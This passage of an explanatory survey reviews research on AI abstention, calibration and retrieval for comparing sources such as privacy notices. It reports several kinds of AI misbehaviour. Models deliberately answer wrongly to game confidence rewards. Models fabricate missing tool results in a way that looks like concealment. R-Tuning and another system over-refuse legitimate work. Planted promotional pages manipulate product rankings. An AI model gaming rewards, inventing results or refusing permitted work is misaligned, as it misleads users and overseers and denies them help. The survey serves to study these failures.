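| Before this training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| After training that penalized refusals and errors equally | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| After TruthRL | 44% | 19% | 37% |

TruthRL gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the version in the second row. Its results are better if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Without the documents, the tradeoff was even better, with 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones.

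Rewarding the model for declining made it too cautious. On the collection used for training, the researchers raised the reward for declining from 0 to +0.5, so a model needed a 75% chance of being right to justify answering. Wrong answers fell by 3 percentage points, from 19% to 16%, but right answers fell by 6, from 57% to 51%.

Wei and colleagues also tested comparison questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?" Before TruthRL training, the model got 40% of them wrong and declined to answer 11%. Afterward, it got 17% wrong and declined 15%. The share it got right must therefore have risen from about 50% to 69%, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from more correct answers and little from refusals.

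That result is encouraging for comparisons, but the researchers could reward right answers only because they had an answer key. There is no such key for whether the payroll company's notice is clearer than Osmery's. A developer could avoid this problem by rewarding the model for detecting missing sources. The training program could remove Osmery's notice from half of the conversations and reward requests for it only in those conversations. It would have a record of which notices it had removed, so it wouldn't need a judgment about which notice was clearer. Shi, Zhao and Song's training on unsolvable math problems, described earlier, worked in a similar way.

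A model trained this way might learn to write only "I don't know", which gives the owner little more than a full refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for teaching generic refusals, or follow-up questions whose quality nobody checks. Its method rewards both the decision to decline and the usefulness of the clarification that follows. In the privacy-notice example, a useful clarification would name the two missing notices and ask for them.

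### Letting the user set the standard

TruthRL's penalty of 1 suits only one attitude to risk. The owner may accept a rough guess when just curious but want near certainty before putting a claim in an advertisement. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow an accuracy target that the user states in the prompt. If the target is p, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above p.

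An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and his colleagues traced this partly to a routine step in the training method. Suppose the model attempts a question four times, inventing an answer twice and declining twice. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 with a target of 50% and 9 with a target of 90%.

| Target | Rewards for the four attempts | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
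|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 90% | −9, −9, 0, 0 | −4.5, −4.5, +4.5, +4.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

The division in the last column erases the difference between the targets, so the model can't learn from these attempts that errors matter more at 90%. He and colleagues left out the division. This created a new problem, because the very large penalties at high targets could then dominate training. They dealt with it by multiplying every reward by a factor that shrinks as the target rises:

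reward at target p = (1 − p)ᵇ × original reward

They raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − p and a wrong one lost p. At any given target, the factor applies equally to right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above p.

The method worked, within limits. Across eight benchmarks, as the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller of the two models went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

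With the larger model, the method failed on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests memory of obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. The shortfall was 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 1 point on HotpotQA, a test adapted from one that supplies passages with each question.

When the model had to answer every SimpleQA-Verified question, it got 8% right. If its accuracy had stayed at 8% whatever the target, it would have fallen short by about 37.5 points on average. The training made the model lose fewer points to wrong answers, apparently because it declined more often. But the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate than before, so it had not learned which of its memories were reliable.

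He and colleagues explain that errors on such a test usually come from missing knowledge, so the model has little basis for telling good answers from bad ones. The two tests aren't equally hard, and HotpotQA questions made up half of the training data, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of having documents instead of relying on memory. The results do fit the earlier finding that models lack a reliable signal for whether they remember something well enough. An assistant with this training would probably decline more comparisons with obscure notices, but the ones it still made might be no better founded.

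Users could also tell a model how confident it must be to answer, which requires no special training. *I-CALM* tries a version of this by describing the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that the stated threshold had little effect on open models. Specifying a format for declining changed how often they declined. In four models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with such a format, raising the threshold increased that rate by at most 3.4 percentage points.

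An owner who adds "only answer if you're 90% sure" may therefore get more refusals, but not answers that are 90% reliable. An instruction to use only the supplied text seems easier for a model to follow, since it nearly eliminated gap-filling in the pilot study described earlier. To follow it, the model has to check a document instead of its own confidence.

### How often models decline when they could have answered

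Anyone who claims that a method reduces unsupported comparisons should also report how often it causes needless refusals. The worst case in Wei and colleagues' results was R-Tuning, an older method. They asked a model each training question 256 times, relabeled the questions it never got right with the answer "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result. The original model had solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After R-Tuning, it declined to answer 91% of them and solved 2%.

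TruthRL didn't have this problem. The model declined 3% of the same math problems and solved 85%, slightly more than before training. Over-refusal therefore comes from particular training methods, and developers can avoid it.

Question-answering systems that use documents can refuse too often as well. *MARO* (2026) tested several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, 90 of which had answers. In one run, one system wrongly refused 18 of those 90, or 20%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%.

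Another system in the study never refused outright. When a question had no answer, it mostly acknowledged the gap and then gave related information. Researchers would conclude that the system behaves correctly if they count such a hedge as abstention, but that it confidently answers questions it has no support for if they count it as an answer. Automatic grading doesn't settle this, since the judge model agreed with people in 45 of 80 cases about whether a response was a refusal, and a set of simple rules agreed in 67.

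The mix of questions can also hide over-refusal. On the 90 answerable questions, two other systems scored higher than the one that refused too often, but with the ten unanswerable questions included, both scored slightly lower than it did. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance, but the reversal shows why a single average is a poor way to report results.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a better design. It gives eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models the same 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science in two versions. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both let the model abstain. A model makes an error if it abstains when the right answer is listed or picks an answer when all of them are wrong.

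A tester could do the same with privacy notices by sending each request twice, once with Osmery's notice attached and once without it. Suppose an assistant asks for the notice in 95 of the 100 conversations where it is missing, and in 40 of the 100 where the owner attached it. The assistant would seem careful from the first result alone, but the second suggests it is mostly reluctant to compare.

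### What "80% sure" should mean

A hedge is useful only if the doubt it expresses matches the model's error rate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

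Suppose an assistant compares 100 pairs of notices. It is 90% sure of 60 verdicts, and 54 of those are right, which is exactly 90%. It is 60% sure of the other 40, but only 16 of those are right, which is 40%. Then:

expected calibration error = (60/100 × 0) + (40/100 × 0.20) = 0.08

A low calibration error doesn't make the stated confidence informative. This assistant was right 70 times out of 100. If it had said "70% sure" every time, its calibration error would have been 0, but the owner couldn't have told which verdicts were more likely to be right.

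Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. They then rewarded both:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right that one notice is clearer than another. If it states 55%, it scores 0.30 on average. If it states 95%, it scores 0.14, because the scoring heavily penalizes confident errors. The model does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its real chance of being right.

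The researchers' main training questions resemble the owner's request in that needed sources were often missing. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it properly required two particular ones. The researchers supplied both for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when a source was missing.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Right, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Right, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
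|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| After rewards for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| After rewards for right answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and did not reduce it on the others. But on unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. A developer who wanted calibrated document comparisons would probably have to train the model on document comparisons.

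This method is also weak on obscure facts. He and colleagues used it to train a larger model and kept only the answers whose stated confidence met the user's target. On SimpleQA-Verified, the average shortfall was again 37 points. Two quite different methods failed on the same test by almost the same amount, which suggests that the problem is missing knowledge more than the choice of reward.

Rewards for calibrated confidence can also backfire. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model can sometimes get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the squared penalties in Damani and colleagues' rule, and the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. If it tries to answer correctly and states 30% confidence, it loses 0.12 on average. If it deliberately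 answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero, it loses almost nothing. Tan and colleagues found that models trained under such rules can learn to do this on real datasets. With the original weighting, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, which is more than the deliberate wrong answer earns.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that avoid this problem while penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. A developer might reasonably make a model slightly underconfident about sources it hasn't read, since few people complain when an assistant knows more than it admitted.

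Some methods estimate a model's confidence without asking the model for it. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, uses the average probability the model gave to each piece of its answer. This needs no extra prompting, but it could work badly for comparisons. Once a model has written "Your notice is clearer than", the word "Osmery's" is easy to predict, so the average may be high even if the model cannot tell which notice is clearer.

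These training experiments used small open models, and today's leading assistants may be better calibrated. But in Wu and Xiao's study of missing definitions, a recent model's stated confidence was no better than chance.

### Whether readers act on a hedge

Even a well-calibrated hedge helps only if readers respond to it. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some.

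Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Readers may take "it's not clear" as a comment on medical science and "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system. But the experiment doesn't firmly establish that first-person wording is better, because the difference between a significant effect and a nonsignificant one may not itself be significant.

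If the result carries over, "yours is probably clearer than Osmery's" is a weak warning, because its only sign of doubt is "probably", which doesn't indicate who is unsure. "I'm not sure, because I haven't seen Osmery's notice" should work better. People may be more careful with medical questions than with a question about a privacy notice, so any hedge could have a smaller effect in the owner's case.

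*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. People judged the answers more accurately when the explanations were reworded to reflect the models' internal confidence. An assistant's long, correct assessment of the owner's own notice could therefore make a baseless sentence about Osmery's more convincing.

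A change in trust may not change what people do, as with the NASA researchers who edited drafts using PaperTrail. Kim and colleagues' participants did change their answers, but choosing an answer to a question takes less effort than checking and rewriting a draft.

### Is a calibrated guess worth having?

Critics object that hedging leaves the unsupported claim in place. "Probably clearer than Osmery's" is no better supported than "clearer than Osmery's". The hedge can also easily get lost when the owner repeats the claim to a client as "Our notice is clearer than Osmery's".

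Defenders can reply that people often make decisions with uncertain information, and that a well-calibrated guess helps them do it. Suppose that telling a client the notice is clearer gains the owner 1 point if the claim is true, but loses 3 if the client discovers that it is false. The claim is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. An estimate of 55% from the assistant is therefore a good reason to stay quiet, and an estimate of 90% is a good reason to speak. "Probably" could describe either estimate, so it doesn't help the owner decide.

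The 90% could legitimately come from a comparison with typical privacy notices, since a model has likely seen many of them in training. If the owner's notice is clearer than nine out of ten notices from large companies, and the assistant knows nothing specific about Osmery's, then 90% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the owner's notice is clearer than Osmery's.

This reply works only if the assistant explains where the estimate comes from. Naming Osmery suggests that the estimate is based on Osmery's notice, when it is based only on what such notices are usually like. The assistant could instead write, "Yours is clearer than most notices I'd expect from a company Osmery's size, but I haven't seen theirs." This gives the owner the useful part of the guess without presenting it as a finding about Osmery.

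The estimate also has to be accurate, and there are reasons to doubt it would be. Models in Attia and Chudziak's study were poor at placing a single political party on a scale, and placing one notice among all others is a similar task. The assistant may also flatter the owner. A developer could check the estimates by asking a panel of readers to compare many pairs of notices, giving the assistant only one notice from each pair, and comparing its stated confidence with the panel's verdicts. Until somebody does this, there is little evidence that a figure such as "90% sure" is accurate.

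The critics have the stronger case when the model barely knows the source, because stated confidence was least reliable for such sources in the training experiments. For a famous book, a calibrated guess could well be better than no answer.

### Hedges against basis statements

A basis statement may help where a hedge doesn't, because the reader learns what to check. An owner who reads "I haven't opened Osmery's notice" knows which document to open, whereas "probably" only lets them decide how much to trust the assistant. Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, since neither of its two wordings included what the answer was based on.

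A direct test would show three groups of people the same comparison, either with no qualification, with "probably", or with "I haven't opened Osmery's notice". The comparison would be true for half of the people in each group and false for the other half. Everyone would get a link to the real notice and write a short message to a client. The researchers would count how many people opened the link and how many repeated the comparison.

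Researchers testing a basis statement would need to count how often people repeat true comparisons and false ones separately. If the statement cut the repetition of both from 60% to 30%, it would only have made people more cautious in general. If people opened the link and then repeated mostly the true comparisons, the statement would have helped them tell true comparisons from false ones.

A fourth group should see a false basis statement, such as "I know Osmery's notice well". People might trust the comparison more with this statement than with no qualification. If so, training models to add basis statements without making the statements accurate could do more harm than leaving them out.

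## Does retrieval fix the problem?

Refusing and hedging leave the owner without a sound comparison. Retrieval can provide one, because an assistant that opens Tarnfield's and Osmery's notices no longer has to guess what they contain. To do this properly, the assistant has to:

1. decide to search instead of answering from memory
2. find the right notice for every company it compares
3. open each notice and read the part that matters, such as the section on deleting data
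4. judge all the notices on the same criterion
5. state the verdict and cite the passages behind it

A mistake at any step can leave the comparison unsupported, and each extra source adds more chances for a mistake. Suppose an assistant has a 95% chance of success at each of three steps (finding a notice, opening it and reading it correctly) and that failures are independent. It would succeed with one competitor's notice 86% of the time (0.95³), with two competitors' notices 74% of the time, and with all five sources in a five-way ranking 46% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real failures often occur together. But most studies of retrieval test one fact at a time, so their success rates are probably too optimistic for comparisons.

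### Deciding to look

Anthropic tests this first step in programming tasks. In an "overconfidence" test from its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a user quotes a teammate's subtly wrong command for software the model never saw in training, and the model has tools for checking it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 more often ran the wrong command and then corrected itself. Mythos 5 got a perfect score in the version without tools, described earlier for Opus 4.8, so a model that admits ignorance when it can't look something up may still fail to check first when it has tools.

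A "lazy investigation" test in the same card consists of questions about code that seem easy but require tracing function calls across several files. Mythos 5 missed only one, about the same as Opus 4.8.

The July card for Opus 5 uses the second name for a different test. The model investigates a failing job and can take a computer out of service, but the computer is healthy and the model should leave it alone. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time and came close to the top score for checking a teammate's command. But a model that never acted would also pass the healthy-computer test. Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on that test because it was more hesitant to act, which Anthropic distinguishes from being more thorough.

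Anthropic describes the tests in the June card as "toy" evaluations that are too short to predict behavior on long tasks well. A risky command also gives a model an obvious reason to check, unlike a question about the best vacuum cleaner. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any of these, never searched when Parikh asked it to recommend brands in 42 product categories.

### Pages that don't open

An assistant that searches may still not get a source's full text. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) first saved real Google results to use in their tests. About 30% of these contained only the short excerpt that appears under a link, because of paywalls and blocks on automated readers.

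The owner may not notice this, because the same page can open normally in a browser. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a program to check web addresses that three models had cited. Websites refused the program access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses, depending on the model. A check with an automated browser found that nearly all of the refused pages were live.

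An excerpt might read, "We explain in plain language how we use your data." That is Osmery's own description of its notice, and an assistant that treats it as the notice has no more evidence than before about how clear the notice is. In a related test, Chen and colleagues put a promotional claim in the excerpt but left the page neutral. Across 13 models, the assistant recommended the promoted product in only 1.2% of cases on average. The models could also see the page, so the test doesn't show what they do when they have only the excerpt.

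The assistant may also open the wrong document. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe Munin, a research assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. They consider a reference that opens the wrong paper worse than one that opens nothing, because Munin can quote the wrong paper accurately and no automatic check will catch the mistake. The same could happen if the assistant opened Tarnfield's notice for job applicants instead of the one for customers.

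When a tool returns nothing, the model sometimes makes up a result. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent developer, summarizes users' bug reports about Anthropic's coding tool. According to these reports, when one of several simultaneous tool calls failed and Claude Code cancelled the others, Opus 4.8 sometimes invented the missing results. The page gives no rate and sells a handbook about such failures, so it is weak evidence. An assistant that requested both competitors' notices at once would face the same situation if one website failed to respond.

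Anthropic documents a similar case in more detail. During an automated audit, Mythos 5 received a placeholder instead of an image and described the image anyway. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases repeatedly labeled the description a fabrication. Anthropic found the same pattern in flagged transcripts from an early version of Opus 5. It warns that the tool's output can be false. Still, these cases are some evidence that a model can register that content is missing and describe it regardless, which looks more like concealment than a faulty memory does.

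### When only part of the evidence arrives

If the assistant finds the owner's and Osmery's notices but not Osmery's section on deletion, the context is relevant but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction by defining a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, and if it supports several conflicting answers, it must show how to choose among them.

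The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so a checker can apply it without knowing the right answer. Two outdated notices would be enough to decide which explains deletion better, even though the verdict might be wrong about the current notices.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. In one standard question set, 55% of the questions came with insufficient context. In such cases, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. The table shows how often three models abstained overall.

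| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 19% |

Part of the decline in abstentions is desirable, since the retrieved text often contained the answer. But the models were also more likely to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they had retrieved text. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. An assistant that would otherwise say it knew nothing about Osmery's notice might therefore judge the notice after finding a news story about the company. These models are two years old, so the percentages don't describe current products.

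The models were still right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. The researchers think this was mostly because the models remembered the answers, but luck also helped. One of their examples is a comparison, "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?", which a model can often get right by guessing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the evidence for some claims but didn't treat every firm verdict as a clear error, because the model might have answered from memory.

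Recent experiments suggest that the problem persists. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removes the correct option from clinical questions but lets models choose "insufficient information". Even the better models chose that answer in fewer than 40% of cases. This is a less direct test than removing the evidence, since it removes only an answer option.

Telling the model to rely on the supplied text reduces wrong answers, but it also reduces correct ones. In one condition of *MisleadQA* (2026), where following the instruction meant abstaining, it raised abstention from 12% to 78%. Answers that matched a misleading option fell from 29% to 15%, while correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. That would be worthwhile only if most of the lost correct answers were guesses rather than sound memories. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% when the text did support the right answer.

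### Reading one document and combining several

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. They often divide the work among several agents, which pass summaries and notes to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open systems to find out where errors enter, comparing sentences written by each agent with the material that agent had received.

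| Agent's job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from or summarize one document | 4% | 1% to 6% | 15% |
| Summarize all the documents from a search | 62% | not tested | not tested |
| Write research notes | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Assemble the final report | 31% | 17% | 93% |

These figures are the shares of sentences with any mistake, including a missing citation, so they aren't rates of false statements. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it, and about 31% of that agent's errors were made-up content. The models also differed, since AI-Q used a small one for note-taking. The automatic grader matched human labels on 38 of 50 sentences (76%).

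Even so, the agents that handled one document at a time did far better than most of those that combined material. Comparing notices means combining material, so an assistant could summarize each notice accurately and still compare them badly, for example by judging the owner's notice on sentence length and Osmery's on layout. The study didn't test for this kind of mistake.

Munin's design partly addresses this problem. For long reports, Munin records each finding in fixed fields, including the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation and the source, so a program can line up the values and flag conflicts. This would work well for comparing how many months each company keeps customer records. It would work for a word like "clearer" only if somebody first defined clarity by things a program can record, such as the number of steps a customer must take to have data deleted.

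### Citations to missing pages, and to real ones

A citation should let the owner check the verdict, but some cited web addresses don't work. Rao and colleagues tested the addresses cited by ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no saved copy of it. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, and 5% to 18% didn't work, including the invented ones.

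In one study, deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. That comparison is misleading because the study covered only two deep research agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, but OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search.

The researchers call their estimates conservative, though a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. Most of the ten models date from 2025 or earlier. In a second test with three somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.1, about 8% of the cited addresses didn't work.

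This failure is easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave those three models a small program that checks whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

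A working link shows only that the page exists. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. The models consistently linked to real, relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities it measured. The owner may click a link, see Osmery's actual notice and assume it supports the verdict.

Comparisons also need different checks from ordinary facts, because the checker needs the passages from every source at once. Fischer and colleagues measured how many of an answer's claims a judge model could find in the passages Munin had retrieved. The judge assessed one passage at a time, so it gave no credit for claims that depended on two passages together. A checker like this would mark "yours is clearer than Osmery's" as unsupported even if both notices were in the context.

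### Several pages, one origin

Suppose the assistant can't open Osmery's notice but finds five blog posts praising it as unusually clear. If all five repeat one anonymous comment, they provide no more evidence than that comment alone.

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice this. They wrote 100 scenarios about invented places and things, each with five web pages that repeat one claim. In one scenario, every page says Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the citations lead back to a forum user who admits to guessing. The researchers counted how often a model presented such a claim as established fact.

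Seven of the 12 models did so in 29% to 96% of scenarios, and the other five in 0% to 5%. To check that those five weren't just rejecting everything, the researchers also wrote versions in which independent records supported the claim. The five models accepted 79% to 100% of these.

In those scenarios, a model could succeed by noticing the forum user's admission without following the citations. The researchers therefore wrote new pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. The table shows how many of 100 claims each accepted, for four of the models.

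| Model | Origin admits weakness | Neutral pages, one shared origin | Neutral pages, two independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |

Haiku 4.5 did well only when the origin was recognizable from its wording. Only three of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and o3, gave answers that depended strongly on the citations. Many of the worst performers are old, and the scenarios are artificial, so the study doesn't show how often these failures happen on the open web. Real pages often omit their sources, which would make a shared origin harder to spot.

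### Rankings built on sellers' own pages

Product rankings have a further problem, because sellers write many of the pages that an assistant finds. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a test of ways to manipulate such rankings, points out that the people who write product descriptions gain from a high rank. An assistant may therefore be comparing advertisements even if it opens every page and quotes it accurately.

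The wording of a product listing can greatly change how a model ranks the product. In one example, *SCI-Defense* (2026) added a passage to the listing for a valve hose that described a buyer's needs, explained why this hose was better than its competitors and disparaged them by name. The hose moved from tenth place to first in a model's ranking. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes how repeated reviews that mention no product features can also distort rankings, although they add no evidence about the product.

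Chen and colleagues tested how often manipulation works by placing promotional pages among the top search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The 13 models recommended the promoted product in 13% of cases on average, but the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Several fake pages that agreed with each other worked better than one fake page that looked official. One official-looking page succeeded 14% of the time, three apparently independent pages 25%, and three pages that cited one another 37%. Adding more distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source didn't.

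These rates apply when the seller has already reached the top of the search results, so they overstate the risk in an average search. They may also understate the influence of ordinary marketing, because the researchers counted only outright recommendations of the promoted product.

Suspicion also causes problems. In a side test with software add-ons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real system for running AI agents, in eight of ten trials where nobody had planted anything. An assistant that distrusts every unfamiliar name would be unfair to small companies such as the owner's.

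### A system that declined when the source was missing

Munin provides the best evidence that retrieval can work. Fischer and colleagues tested it on 199 questions whose answers were in papers in its collection, and compared it with the same models without its tools. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics cards.

| What the model had | Right | Wrong | Declined |
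|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| The question and the top five search results | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Munin, searching only its own collection | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| Munin, also searching the web | 87% | 5% | 8% |

The researchers conclude from the second row that simple retrieval is worse than none. It did produce fewer right answers, but it also reduced wrong answers by almost half. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, adding the five search results helped overall.

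The second row also seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that retrieved text made models abstain less. But without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined most questions, while Qwen3.8 declined almost none. The questions, instructions and documents differed too, so retrieved text doesn't change every model's abstention rate in the same direction.

In another test, the researchers asked about 100 papers that don't exist. They identified 80 by a fake DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper, and described the other 20 by title and claim. Qwen3.6 correctly declined 98 times and Qwen3.8 all 100 times, even though both could search the web. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, declined at least 72 times, and another 20 of its attempts ended without an answer. None of the models cited a paper from the collection in place of the nonexistent one.

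A third test is closer to the problem of Osmery's notice, which exists but which a model may not be able to access. The researchers turned off web access and asked 50 questions twice, once with the source papers in the collection and once after removing them. Qwen3.6 had answered 32 questions correctly with the papers present. After they were removed, it declined 88% of those questions and answered three wrongly. Qwen3.8 had answered 27 correctly, and it then declined 89% of them and answered one wrongly. However, even with the papers available, Qwen3.6 had declined 30% of all the questions and Qwen3.8 had declined 42%, so part of this success reflects general caution.

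Fischer and colleagues, who built Munin, credit its design for these refusals because different models behaved similarly with it. But they ran both tests of missing papers only with Munin, so the results don't show how often the same models would have declined without it. Munin has a mode for comparing documents, but the test questions asked for facts, usually from a single paper.

### Design features that seem to help

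The strongest evidence is for letting the model read the original text. An earlier version of Munin summarized each paper and reasoned from the summary. When Fischer and colleagues replaced it with a version that reads the full text, accuracy rose from 50% to 86%. Hirsch and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with extracts from the sources, and told the agent writing the report to avoid uncited information. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

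Munin's reader also has to quote the sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. This makes answers harder to invent, but the reader still misinterpreted a real sentence in about 9% of those it gave.

When the reader finds no answer, it reports why. The paper may not contain the answer, the file may be unreadable, or the reference may match several papers. An assistant comparing notices needs to make the same distinction. It can count a missing mention of deletion against Osmery's notice if it read the notice, but not if Osmery's website blocked it. For long reports, Munin also records whether it read each source in full or saw only an abstract or excerpt.

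Warnings about weak sources have to reach the model that writes the answer. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognized 97 of their 100 weak claims. But when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its earlier judgment as a separate label cut that number to three. With correct labels from a stronger model, GPT-4o and three similar models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. The models nearly always followed the labels, so wrong labels led to corresponding errors.

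A separate check for missing evidence can also help. Joren and colleagues used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when the model should abstain, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by 2% to 10%. They didn't make it abstain whenever the context was insufficient, because that would have lost the correct answers it could give from memory.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence. A developer could enforce this for comparisons with a program that runs before the assistant gives a verdict. The program would require a quotation from each source on the chosen criterion, taken from a page the assistant had opened. Without a quotation from Osmery's notice, the assistant would have to ask for the notice or leave Osmery out. The program couldn't determine which notice was clearer, but the owner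 could decide by reading the two deletion sections side by side.
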